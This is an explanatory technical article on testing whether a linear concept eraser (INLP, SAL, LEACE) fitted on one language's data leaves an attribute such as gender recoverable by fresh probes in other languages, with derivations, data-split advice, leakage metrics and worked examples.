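# Testing whether an attribute erased with one language's data can still be recovered in other languages

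## Background: probes, linear erasers and multilingual representations

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages. It represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers, which usually carries more information than the task needs, such as the gender of the person described, whether a noun is singular or plural, or the language of the text. Concept erasure is a family of methods for removing one such labelled property, the attribute, from the vectors while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Some people use it for fairness, for example to keep a classifier from using job applicants' gender. Others use it to study a model by removing an attribute and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

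An eraser is a fixed transformation applied to the vectors to remove the attribute. Fitting one requires vectors labelled with the attribute, and labelled data are plentiful in English but scarce in most other languages. The obvious shortcut is to fit the eraser on one or a few source languages and then apply it to every language the model handles. The left-out languages are those whose data were not used for fitting. This article covers how to test whether the attribute is gone from the vectors for those languages.

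### Representations and probes

A model such as multilingual BERT (mBERT) splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a vector for each token at every layer. Researchers combine the token vectors to get one vector for the whole text. Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, represented short online biographies in English, French and Spanish by averaging the last-layer vectors of all the tokens in each one.

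A probe is a classifier trained on such vectors to predict an attribute, while the language model stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies the vector x by a set of weights w, adds a constant b, and predicts the attribute from the value of wᵀx + b. Gonen and colleagues trained a linear probe in each language to predict the gender of a biography's subject. On held-out biographies, the probes were right 99.27% of the time in English, 97.50% in French and 85.97% in Spanish. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.71% of the time in English and 72.58% in Spanish, so the English probe beats this baseline by 46 points and the Spanish probe by 13. A high score shows that the attribute can be predicted linearly from the vectors, but not that the model uses it. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, treat these as separate claims that need separate evidence.

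Languages share part of this space. The usual explanation is that a network with limited parameters does better to learn one direction for "plural" and reuse it than to learn a new one for every language. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* and offer evidence from two models, Llama-3-8B, whose training text was mostly English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few directions (features) drawn from a large set. For every grammatical attribute and language, they trained a probe and identified the 32 features that most influenced it. The overlap between these sets across languages reached 50%, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender.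 When they switched off the features that at least two languages shared, the probes' performance on Llama-3 fell to 61% on average. They trained the autoencoders on a mostly English corpus, which may favour directions that English also uses, so the overlap could be somewhat overstated. Gonen and colleagues found the same kind of sharing without autoencoders. Their English gender probe, applied unchanged to French biographies, was right 95.97% of the time.

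Languages share representations only partially, and the degree of sharing varies with how the model was trained. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small matched models, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages. They aligned pairs of models on 3,000 common English words, then compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts. In all 32 comparisons, bilingual models differed from English-only models more than English-only models with different random seeds differed from each other, so even the representation of English depends on whether the model also learned another language. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports a measure of concept sharing between English and Chinese that is near zero for GPT-2, a predominantly English model, and higher for multilingual Llama and Qwen models. In *Linear representations of grammaticality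 in neural language models* (2026), grammaticality probes transferred between languages with little loss in the Llama models but large losses in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Consistent with these results, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a large common subspace and, for each language, a smaller residue tied to its script, tokenization and word forms. That evidence comes from the model's weights, though, and representation vectors need not follow the same pattern.

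### Linear guardedness

The definition of successful erasure now in common use is linear guardedness, as stated in *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023). Vectors x linearly guard an attribute if no linear predictor of the form b + Wx achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. This must hold for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression. *LEACE* adapted the idea from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022), which stated it in terms of how much information a given family of classifiers can extract.

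Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class of the attribute has the same mean vector.

If all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average convex loss than the best constant predictor. For a convex loss, the average loss over a set of points is at least the loss at their average point (Jensen's inequality), so moving every point to its class mean can't increase a linear predictor's average loss. Because the class means are equal, the predictor would then give the same output for every point, as a constant predictor does.

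If the best logistic regression is constant, with W = 0, then the gradient of the loss with respect to W must be zero at W = 0. For each class, this gradient is a nonzero multiple of the difference between the mean of that class and the mean of all the other points, so the two means must be equal.

An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of the vector has zero covariance with the attribute's label. When the attribute has two values, an eraser of the form Px + b, with P a matrix, achieves linear guardedness if and only if Pd = 0. Here d = m₁ − m₀ is the class-mean difference, where m₁ and m₀ are the average vectors of the two classes.

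The word "convex" matters because accuracy is not a convex loss. For example, in a one-dimensional representation with two classes of equal size, every member of class A could sit at 0, with two thirds of class B at −1 and the remaining third at 2. Both means are 0, so a logistic regression fits a constant, but a hand-picked cut-off at −0.5 classifies 83% of the cases correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal means also don't make every linear score uninformative as measured by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. However, a probe fitted to the optimum of a strictly convex loss will give a constant score on its fitting data and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. An older definition, from the 2020 work that introduced the INLP eraser, requires that no linear classifier beat the majority guess in accuracy. The example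 fails that definition but meets the newer one.

Guardedness is also a property of a whole dataset and may not hold in its subsets. For example, the subject's gender may be hidden across all biographies but still recoverable from those of nurses alone. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports a case where overall linear leakage was low but separate probes within each task class could still detect the attribute. Each language in a multilingual dataset is also a subset, so an attribute guarded across the whole dataset may still be recoverable within one language.

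### Three linear erasers

Iterative Nullspace Projection, or INLP, comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For a binary attribute it runs as follows. Train a linear classifier on the vectors and call its weights w₁. Remove from every vector its component along w₁, which means multiplying by

P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ / (w₁ᵀw₁).

The classifier's output is now the same for every input. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, remove its direction w₂, and continue until no new classifier beats the majority guess. The eraser is the product of all the projections:

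g(x) = Pₙ … P₂P₁x.

Each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so the product of the projections is itself a projection, and n rounds remove n dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, which assigns one vector to each English word, and the accuracy of a linear gender classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%. They used 300 classifiers for BERT vectors of biographies.

INLP needs many rounds because guardedness requires the eraser to cancel d, and INLP cancels w₁ instead. The two directions usually differ, since a good classifier gives little weight to coordinates in which both classes vary widely, even if the class means are far apart there. After the first round the class means still differ by d − w₁(w₁ᵀd)/(w₁ᵀw₁), which is zero only if w₁ is parallel to d. The next classifier can use this remaining difference. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove part of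 speech, an attribute with 18 values, from BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions and a classifier still did better than the majority guess. INLP therefore guarantees only that the classifiers it found along the way give the same output for every erased vector. With enough rounds, new classifiers also fail on the training data, but this may not hold for other data.

Removing d directly is quicker. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, did so with one projection and got linear protection comparable to 35 rounds of INLP, with less disturbance to the neighbourhoods of unrelated words. Their mean projection is a special case of a more general eraser, Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), which Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) set out in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. SAL starts from the covariance between the vectors and the labels.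 With both centred on zero, and each label written as a vector z, compute

Ω = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢzᵢᵀ.

Take the singular value decomposition Ω = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are orthogonal directions in the representation space, in order of how strongly they covary with the label. Keep the first k of them as a matrix Uₖ and project them out:

g(x) = x − UₖUₖᵀx.

For a binary attribute, Ω has a single direction, d, and the formula becomes x − d(dᵀx)/(dᵀd), which is mean projection. For an attribute with more values, Shao and colleagues choose the smallest k for which the largest singular value exceeds the (k+1)th by a set factor. Belrose and colleagues showed that SAL guarantees linear guardedness on the fitting data if k equals the full rank of Ω. A smaller k carries no such guarantee. Centring also matters. On GloVe vectors, Shao and colleagues found that removing one direction left gender fully predictable,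 while removing two reduced accuracy to 50.2%. One direction should be enough for a binary attribute. The likely reason it wasn't is that they did not centre the data, so the first direction mostly captured the overall mean. Shao and colleagues also give a kernel version for nonlinear information, and researchers have since adapted SAL to several languages at once.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), the eraser that gave Belrose and colleagues' paper its title, keeps SAL's aim and asks in addition for the smallest possible edit. Let m be the mean of all the vectors and S their covariance matrix. LEACE subtracts m and rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions (whitening). In that space it finds the component that covaries with the label, converts it back to the original scale, and subtracts it from x. For a binary attribute the whole procedure collapses into one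 line:

r(x) = x − d · (dᵀS⁻¹(x − m)) / (dᵀS⁻¹d).

The fraction measures how far x lies toward one class, and the correction subtracts that multiple of d from x. This makes the class means equal. If a share p of the data belongs to class 1, then m₁ = m + (1 − p)d. At x = m₁ the fraction equals 1 − p, so LEACE subtracts (1 − p)d and moves m₁ to m. It also moves the mean of class 0 to m.

LEACE uses an oblique projection, which can change the vectors less than the orthogonal projections used by INLP and SAL. In a made-up example, the vectors have two coordinates with variances 3 and 1 and covariance 1, and two classes of equal size have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). SAL turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), while LEACE turns it into (x₂, x₂). Both make the class means equal. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the best linear guess of it from the second, and this guess has the same mean in both classes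 because the second coordinate does. The average squared change is 2 for LEACE and 3 for SAL. Belrose and colleagues proved that no affine eraser that achieves guardedness has a smaller average squared change, in the Euclidean norm or any other norm that comes from an inner product.

LEACE did less damage than SAL when Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. LEACE needs to remove one dimension to erase a binary attribute, and it removed 17 to erase the 18 parts of speech in BERT. The erased attribute can also be the language of the text. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) uses LEACE to erase language and treats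 what it removes as the language-specific part of the vector.

SAL at full rank and LEACE achieve exact guardedness on the sample used to estimate the means and covariances. This guardedness does not automatically hold on unseen data, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, because a new sample has slightly different means. More fitting data shrinks that error as long as the new sample comes from the same distribution. For INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues likewise assume a large enough training set drawn from the same distribution as the test data, and they admit that this is hard to achieve in practice.

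A left-out language does not meet the condition, however much source-language data is added. Its texts have different words and grammar, and often a different script. Its two classes also have their own means, and the difference between those means may point only partly in the direction that the eraser removes. For the attribute to be linearly guarded in that language, the eraser's matrix P would have to cancel this difference too, and fitting INLP, SAL or LEACE on the source language does not ensure that. It is therefore an open question whether a new probe, trained on the left-out language after erasure, can still recover the attribute.

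## How to set up the recovery test

The recovery test has four steps:

1. Fit the eraser on labelled vectors from the source language, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Apply it to labelled vectors from the left-out language.
3. Train a recovery probe on some of these erased vectors.
4. Score the probe on other erased vectors, which played no part in steps 1 and 3.

Gonen and colleagues followed this pattern with gender in mBERT. They ran INLP for 100 rounds on English biographies, applied the resulting projection to French ones, and trained a logistic regression probe to predict gender from the projected French vectors. Accuracy in French fell only slightly, from 97.8% before erasure to 95.1%. When they ran INLP on the French biographies instead, accuracy fell to 71.4%, no better than always guessing the more common gender.

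### Why the probe must be new

Step 3 is needed, even though reusing a probe trained before erasure would take less compute, because the old probe only shows whether the eraser disturbed the one direction that probe relies on. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a representation stores a binary attribute y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out leaves (0, y). The old probe now gives the same output for every input, while a new probe predicts y from the second coordinate with no loss.

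Jiang found the same thing in small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction and fitted a new probe, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988 in one model and stayed at 1.000 in another. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

Frozen probes are even more misleading across languages. After INLP's projection, each of its own classifiers gives the same answer for every input, whatever the language. If Gonen and colleagues had reused a classifier from the English rounds on the projected French biographies, it would have assigned all of them the same gender. The erasure would have seemed to work in French, even though a new probe still predicted gender there correctly 95.1% of the time.

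Punglia and colleagues compared frozen and retrained probes in four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attribute was the language of the text. They fitted their subspaces on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, in English and in machine translations into ten other languages. They recorded the model's internal vector at the last token of each prompt, averaged these vectors within each language, and extracted up to ten directions along which the eleven averages differ. A second method, DiffPCA, instead finds directions along which the vectors of a single problem vary across translations.

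They then tested the subspaces on a different corpus, MGSM, which has 250 grade-school problems that professionals translated into the same eleven languages. They projected ten directions out of the MGSM vectors and trained logistic regression probes to identify the language. In each of five folds, they trained on 200 problems and tested on the other 50, keeping all eleven versions of a problem together. They trained the frozen probe on the original vectors and the retrained probe on the projected ones. Before projection, the probes identified the language correctly every time. The table gives the results for one middle layer of each model.

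| Model | Frozen probe, language directions removed | Frozen probe, highest-variance directions removed | Frozen probe, random directions removed | Retrained probe, language directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |

Language information remained decodable in all four models after the projection. The retrained probe's accuracy never fell below 99.7% at any layer, number of directions or projection strength that Punglia and colleagues tried. Judging by the frozen probe alone, the projection would have seemed to remove most of this information from three models and almost none from the fourth. Some settings only shrank the targeted component instead of deleting it. A linear probe can undo that exactly, for example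 by doubling its weights along directions that the edit halved.

The frozen probe's losses were not specific to language. Removing the ten directions of highest variance, which Punglia and colleagues found without using language labels, hurt the probe about as much.

This experiment measures decodability after erasure, but it leaves out no language. All eleven were used to fit the subspaces, and only the corpus changed. The ten directions from the averages cover every difference among the eleven MATH averages, so deleting them should leave language linearly guarded on the MATH vectors. On MGSM, the same projection left language fully decodable. An eraser can therefore fail on a new corpus even in the languages it was fitted on. Language is also unusually easy to decode, since nearly every word reveals it, so these figures don't predict how much of a subtler attribute would survive.

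### Keeping the data apart

The eraser's fitting data, the probe's training data and the test data must be disjoint, because each kind of overlap distorts the result differently.

A probe trained on the data used to fit the eraser may underestimate how much of the attribute can be recovered, because guardedness may hold only on that data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested this for LEACE on image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. Linear probes had the expected AUROC of 0.5 on the fitting data, but probes trained and tested on photographs of other people averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. To get the higher figures, the paper split the people in each training fold 80 to 20, fitted the eraser on the larger part, trained the probes on the smaller part, and scored them on a separate fold.

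This overlap can occur in translated corpora even when the source and left-out languages differ. If the French texts are translations of the English texts used to fit the eraser, both samples describe the same people and share the same accidental patterns. The English eraser may then remove differences in the French sample that it would miss in new French documents.

If the eraser's fitting data include the test data, the probe's score can fall below chance. Suppose an in-language eraser is fitted on a whole French dataset, which is then split 80 to 20 for the probe with the same class proportions in both parts. The eraser makes the class means equal over the whole dataset, so any difference between them in the 80% comes with an opposite difference, four times as large, in the 20%. A probe that learns the first difference will tend to rank the test examples in the wrong order. *The Same Analysis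 Approach* (2017), a paper on decoding brain scans, describes a similar effect. If a dataset has equally sized classes and each example is tested in turn, a classifier that always guesses the more common training class scores 0%, because removing the test example leaves its own class one short. A score well below chance therefore points to a design mistake and shouldn't count as unusually thorough erasure.

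Overlap between the probe's training and test data usually raises the score, because the probe can learn to recognise particular documents. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) found that every model tested decoded brain recordings more accurately when the same stimuli appeared in training and test data. The usual remedy is to split by source. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship in Romanian texts, gives each source text a group label, assigns whole groups to training, validation or test, and only then cuts the texts into chunks.

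In multilingual data, the group has to include translations. A French biography and its Spanish translation describe the same person, so a probe trained on several languages could learn that person's gender from one version and reuse it on the other. *JWSign* (2023), a collection of Bible translations in sign languages, calls it "cross-contamination" when the same sentence appears in training data in one language and in test data in another, and notes that a well-known translation dataset gives over-optimistic scores because of it. Other related texts pose a similar risk. *MFAQ* (2021), a dataset of frequently asked questions, keeps one company's French and Spanish sites on the same side of the split. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, also excludes paraphrases and any two cases derived from the same original.

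Strict grouping leaves less data for training. *WikiLingua* (2020), a summarization dataset, assigns an English article to the test set if it is parallel to a test article in any of four other languages or overlaps with one in topic. This moved about 72,000 English articles to the test set and left about 69,000 for training and development.

The same rule works for erasers, though these examples come from other tasks. Each document should go into one of the three sets, along with all of its translations, excerpts and near-copies, before anything is fitted. Any tuning, such as choosing the probe's regularization penalty or the number of dimensions to remove, should use only data outside the test set.

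### Measuring leakage

Leakage is the share of above-chance decodability that survives erasure:

leakage = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance).

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than chance after erasure, and 1 means erasure made no difference. A linear projection can't lower the training loss of an optimally fitted linear probe, because every linear predictor on the projected vectors is also a linear predictor on the originals. Test scores can still move slightly in either direction, so values slightly below 0 or above 1 are noise. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses the same formula with AUROC as the score and 0.5 as chance, and calls the result retention. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) also reports erasure as a ratio, but in terms of how much information the vectors carry about the attribute.

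The table applies the formula to the accuracies that Gonen and colleagues reported. Chance accuracy is the share of the more common gender in each language's dataset. The scores before erasure differ by up to 0.3 points from those in their experiment on transferring probes.

| Eraser fitted on | Tested on | Before | After | Chance | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.5% | 0.90 |
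| English | Spanish | 85.7% | 82.8% | 72.6% | 0.78 |
| French | English | 99.3% | 97.6% | 53.7% | 0.96 |
| French | Spanish | 85.7% | 82.6% | 72.6% | 0.76 |
| Spanish | English | 99.3% | 98.1% | 53.7% | 0.97 |
| Spanish | French | 97.8% | 94.9% | 71.5% | 0.89 |

The English eraser lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount in French (2.7 points) and Spanish (2.9 points), yet leakage was 0.90 in French and 0.78 in Spanish because the Spanish probe started only 13 points above chance. This small denominator also makes the Spanish figure less certain. An error of two points in the score after erasure changes leakage by 0.15 in Spanish but only 0.04 in English. The same problem affects any comparison between languages whose probes start at different levels.

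Accuracy in a left-out language should be compared with that language's own chance level. Always guessing the same class can score 72.6% in Spanish, which would look like strong recovery against the English chance level of 53.7%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because it averages the accuracies of the individual classes, so a constant guess scores 50% on any two-class dataset. Accuracy and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55 in one of Jiang's tasks, counting open brackets in Python code, where only 7 of the 16 possible labels occurred.

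Accuracy can also hide leakage when the classes are very unequal in size. Suppose that 90% of texts belong to class A and 10% to class B, and that a single coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean 0 in A and 1 in B. The most accurate classifier predicts B only when the coordinate is above about 2.7. Its accuracy is 90.1%, compared with 90% for always guessing A, even though the coordinate has an AUROC of 0.76. Balanced accuracy with the same cut-off is only 52%, but it rises to 69% if the probe gives both classes equal weight in training, which moves the cut-off to 0.5. It therefore makes sense to report AUROC, or balanced accuracy from a probe trained with class weights, and to use the same measure before and after erasure.

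### Small samples

Left-out languages usually have few labels, which is often why nobody fitted an eraser on them. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) adapted SAL to several source languages and tested it partly on tweets labelled with their authors' gender, race, age and country. There were about 32,000 training tweets in English but only about 800 in Portuguese, with a test set 20% to 25% as large. With 180 test tweets, an accuracy of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way. If chance were 50% and the probe had scored 75% before erasure, leakage would be 0.40, but given the uncertainty in the 60% score alone, it could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.69.

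Cross-validation uses scarce labels better than a single split, but it makes uncertainty harder to calculate. *The Same Analysis Approach* notes that a standard binomial test on one cross-validated accuracy finds too many significant results, both above and below chance. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) adds that theoretical chance levels can mislead when test sets are small. The accuracy estimates may also be biased. In simulations for *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016), cross-validation tended to overestimate low accuracies and underestimate high ones. If the same holds for probes on text, cross-validation would raise the score after a successful erasure and lower the score before it, and both errors would inflate the leakage estimate.

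You can bootstrap an interval for leakage as a whole by resampling the test documents with replacement, recomputing both scores on each resample, and taking the middle 95% of the resulting ratios. Each resample should keep documents together with their translations and use the same documents for the before and after scores. Punglia and colleagues did this for their text-generation results, drawing 4,000 resamples of the 250 problems and keeping all languages and conditions of a problem together. The bootstrap doesn't capture the variation from training a different probe, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes about its own intervals, so it also helps to repeat the training on several splits.

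A score can also exceed chance by luck, so it helps to know by how much. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* estimates this margin by permutation and counts a score as leakage only if it exceeds chance by more than the margin. The margin was 0.023 AUROC for the face images and 0.078 for a smaller set of chest X-rays with a rarer attribute, so an AUROC of 0.55 would count as leakage in the first dataset but not in the second.

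### Reference conditions

A recovery score is hard to interpret without four reference conditions that use the same probe and the same splits.

The no-erasure condition gives the "before" score and shows whether the probe could decode the attribute in the left-out language. If the probe was already near chance, a low score after erasure doesn't show whether the eraser worked, and the denominator of the leakage formula is close to zero.

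**An eraser fitted on the left-out language** shows whether the erasure method works when it has the right data. If this eraser fails too, the cause may be too few labels or too few removed dimensions, and you learn little about transfer between languages. Gonen and colleagues' in-language erasers brought accuracy down to chance in all three languages, so INLP itself can't explain the high leakage they found across languages. Shao and colleagues made a similar comparison, but instead of decodability they measured the gap between men and women in a profession classifier's true positive rate. In Llama-3.1-8B, an eraser fitted on French reduced this gap on French biographies from 25.0 to 19.3 points, while erasers fitted on one other language reduced it to 24.6 on average.

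The in-language eraser needs fitting data separate from the probe's, ideally with the same number of examples as the source-language eraser. Its leakage on new data won't be exactly zero, so cross-language leakage is best compared with the in-language eraser's leakage.

**A random projection of equal rank** shows whether the score fell only because the vectors lost dimensions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) used this control when erasing grammatical properties from BERT with INLP and measuring how well the model still predicted words. To erase the grammatical relations between words, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. Removing 738 random dimensions lowered it to 12%, so most of the damage came from the number of dimensions removed. For coarse parts of speech, INLP removed 264 dimensions and accuracy fell to 62%, while random removal left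 it at 90%. These figures measure word prediction, but the same comparison applies to a recovery probe. It matters most for INLP, which often removes many dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random projections did more harm than INLP in two of three cases, but never more than mean projection or LEACE.

Random directions often carry little of the vectors' variance, so they can be too weak a control. Jiang also tested random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Punglia and colleagues used the highest-variance directions, which are a stricter control of the same kind.

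Training the probe on randomly shuffled labels measures its chance-level score and can expose errors in the splits or the scoring code. Punglia and colleagues' shuffled probes scored between 8.6% and 9.3%, close to the theoretical 9.1% for eleven languages. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a related control that assigns a random label to each word, which a probe can learn only by memorising. The gap between the real and control scores, called selectivity, indicates how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the representation.

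Shuffling labels can also control for a correlated property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict a model's success from its hidden states, but success rates varied with a state's position in the text. It therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, separately in each fold. The real probes still beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they had learned more than position. In the biographies, shuffling gender within each profession would preserve, for example, the share of women among nurses. Any remaining advantage for the real labels would show that the probe decoded gender beyond what profession reveals.

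### Comparable attributes and corpora

The test assumes that the attribute is the same in both languages, which is not always true even when the labels have the same name. French and Spanish mark the grammatical gender of most nouns and adjectives, so a biography can indicate its subject's gender through many words that would be neutral in English. Shao and colleagues suggest that such differences make gender especially hard to erase across languages. When the attribute differs in this way, the eraser may have removed it as it appears in English, and the probe may be recovering a form that exists only in French.

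Labels can differ in other ways. In the tweets that Shao and colleagues used, the country attribute separates authors in the United States from everyone else. This division is much less meaningful for Polish-language authors than for English-language ones, and Shao and colleagues left Polish out of this comparison because one class was far too small. In the Spanish biographies, the gender labels come from rules based on names and pronouns. Spanish often omits the subject pronoun, which may make the labels less reliable and help explain why the probe was only 86% accurate even before erasure.

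One way to check whether two languages share the attribute is to apply a source-language probe to the left-out language before any erasure. The English gender probe's 96% accuracy on French biographies shows that the two sets of labels have much in common, but the languages may still encode gender in partly different directions.

The corpora also have to be comparable. Translated corpora keep the content constant, so if the eraser does worse in French, the difference comes from the language or the translation. But translated text may not resemble what people write in the language. Shao and colleagues raise this concern about culturally specific bias, and they collected original Russian and Portuguese posts from a programming forum instead. With translated corpora, versions of the same document can also more easily end up in different splits.

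Independently collected corpora avoid these problems but differ in content. Gonen and colleagues, for example, had 255,682 English biographies from 28 professions but only 42,773 French ones from 19 professions, and the gender balance also differed. An eraser fitted on English could fail on the French biographies because they are in French, or because they describe different people in different jobs. The second possibility is serious, because a change of corpus was enough to make Punglia and colleagues' projection fail in the languages it was fitted on.

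A second corpus in the source language can show whether an eraser fails because the language changed or because the corpus did. For example, an eraser fit on one English corpus can be tested on a second English corpus and on the French one. If leakage is 0.1 on the second English corpus and 0.9 on the French one, most of the failure comes from the change of language. If leakage is instead 0.8 on the second English corpus, the eraser does not transfer well even within English, and the French result is weak evidence of how differently the attribute is represented in the two languages.

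## Why an attribute erased in one language survives in another

Suppose the attribute has two values, and let d_A and d_B be the differences between its class means in the source language A and the left-out language B. Linear guardedness means equal class means, so an eraser fitted on A works in B only if it also cancels d_B. Whether it does depends on the directions of d_A and d_B.

### The parallel-means condition

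LEACE subtracts a multiple of d_A from every vector. The size of that multiple depends on the mean m and covariance matrix S of the data from A, and both stay fixed when you apply the eraser to B. To find what remains of the attribute in B, average the erased vectors within each class and subtract one average from the other. The mean m cancels, because it shifts both classes by the same amount. The remaining difference is

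d_B′ = d_B − d_A · (d_AᵀS⁻¹d_B) / (d_AᵀS⁻¹d_A).

The second term is the oblique projection of d_B onto d_A. If d_B = c·d_A for some number c, the fraction equals c and the two terms cancel. Conversely, if d_B′ is zero, then d_B is a multiple of d_A. So the eraser achieves linear guardedness in B exactly when the two class-mean differences are parallel. Because c can be any number, the eraser still works if the classes in B lie closer together than in A, or in the opposite order.

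The covariance S affects how much of d_A the eraser subtracts but not the direction of what it subtracts, so no choice of S can fix an eraser whose d_A points the wrong way. Mean projection (SAL for a binary attribute) also subtracts a multiple of d_A, so the same condition applies.

LEACE and mean projection leave the same amount of linearly decodable information in B. A linear probe on erased vectors computes wᵀPx, where P is the eraser's matrix. This is the same as applying the weights Pᵀw to the original vector, and Pᵀw can be any weight vector orthogonal to the directions that P cancels. Both erasers cancel only d_A, so a recovery probe has the same predictors to choose from in either case. Without a regularization penalty, it will reach the same accuracy. LEACE changes the vectors less, which is an advantage for their other uses, but it protects the attribute in B no better or worse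 than mean projection does.

In the two-coordinate example from the Background section, LEACE turned (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂) and SAL turned it into (0, x₂), so a probe can use only x₂ after either one. Suppose the class means in B differ by (0, 2), at right angles to their difference in A. SAL leaves this difference unchanged, while LEACE turns it into (2, 2), which increases the distance between the class means from 2 to 2.8. This doesn't help a probe, because LEACE copies the noise in x₂ along with the difference. The distance between class means after erasure is therefore a poor substitute for a recovery probe.

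For attributes with more than two values, *LEACE* proves that an affine eraser guards the attribute in a dataset if and only if its matrix maps every column of that dataset's covariance between vectors and labels to zero. An eraser fitted on A therefore guards the attribute in B only if all the class-mean differences in B lie within the span of those in A. For INLP, d_B must lie within the span of the removed classifier directions. This is a looser condition than being parallel to d_A because INLP usually removes many directions.

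Two vectors estimated in a space with hundreds of dimensions are never exactly parallel, so some of the attribute will nearly always survive in B. The practical question is how much survives.

### A worked example

Suppose that in both languages the two classes are equally common, and that within each class the vectors are normally distributed around the class mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In B, the class means are 3 apart. The cosine between d_A and d_B is 0.777, the similarity that Gonen and colleagues found between the weights of their first English and first French gender classifiers. Because the noise is equal in all directions, classifier weights point the same way as class-mean differences, and LEACE is the same as mean projection.

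The best linear probe trained on B measures each vector's position along d_B and uses a cut-off halfway between the class means. Each mean is 1.5 standard deviations from the cut-off, so the probe's accuracy is Φ(1.5) = 93.3%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

The best probe trained on A measures position along d_A instead. B's class means are 3 × 0.777 = 2.33 apart along that direction, so A's probe classifies B correctly with probability Φ(1.17) = 87.8%, provided its cut-off also falls halfway between those means.

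The eraser fitted on A deletes the d_A direction. The remaining difference in B has length 3 × √(1 − 0.777²) = 1.89, so a new probe trained on B has an accuracy of Φ(0.94) = 82.7%. Leakage is therefore (82.7 − 50) / (93.3 − 50) = 0.76, even though A's probe transferred well.

In this example the squared distances add up (2.33² + 1.89² = 3²). The better A's probe transfers, the less is left for a new probe to find. But the two scores don't change at the same rate, as the table shows for other cosines.

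| Cosine between d_A and d_B | A's probe applied to B | New probe on B after erasure | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.3% | 90.3% | 0.93 |
| 0.777 | 87.8% | 82.7% | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 91.1% | 74.3% | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 92.3% | 68.0% | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 93.1% | 58.4% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 0 |

At a cosine of 0.95, A's probe scores only one point lower on B than B's own probe, yet 42% of the above-chance decodability survives erasure. A probe can therefore transfer almost perfectly to another language even when erasure leaves much of the attribute decodable there.

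Leakage also depends on how easy the attribute was to decode before erasure. If the class means in B are 6 apart instead of 3, with the cosine still at 0.777, accuracy only falls from 99.9% to 97.1%, and leakage rises to 0.94. Classes this far apart can still be separated by a probe after erasure removes a large part of the difference between them.

If all of B's vectors are shifted by one unit along d_A, the transferred probe drops from 88% to 78% because it still uses A's cut-off. Such a shift may happen because languages occupy somewhat different regions of the space. The recovery probe learns its own cut-off from B's data, so it still scores 83%.

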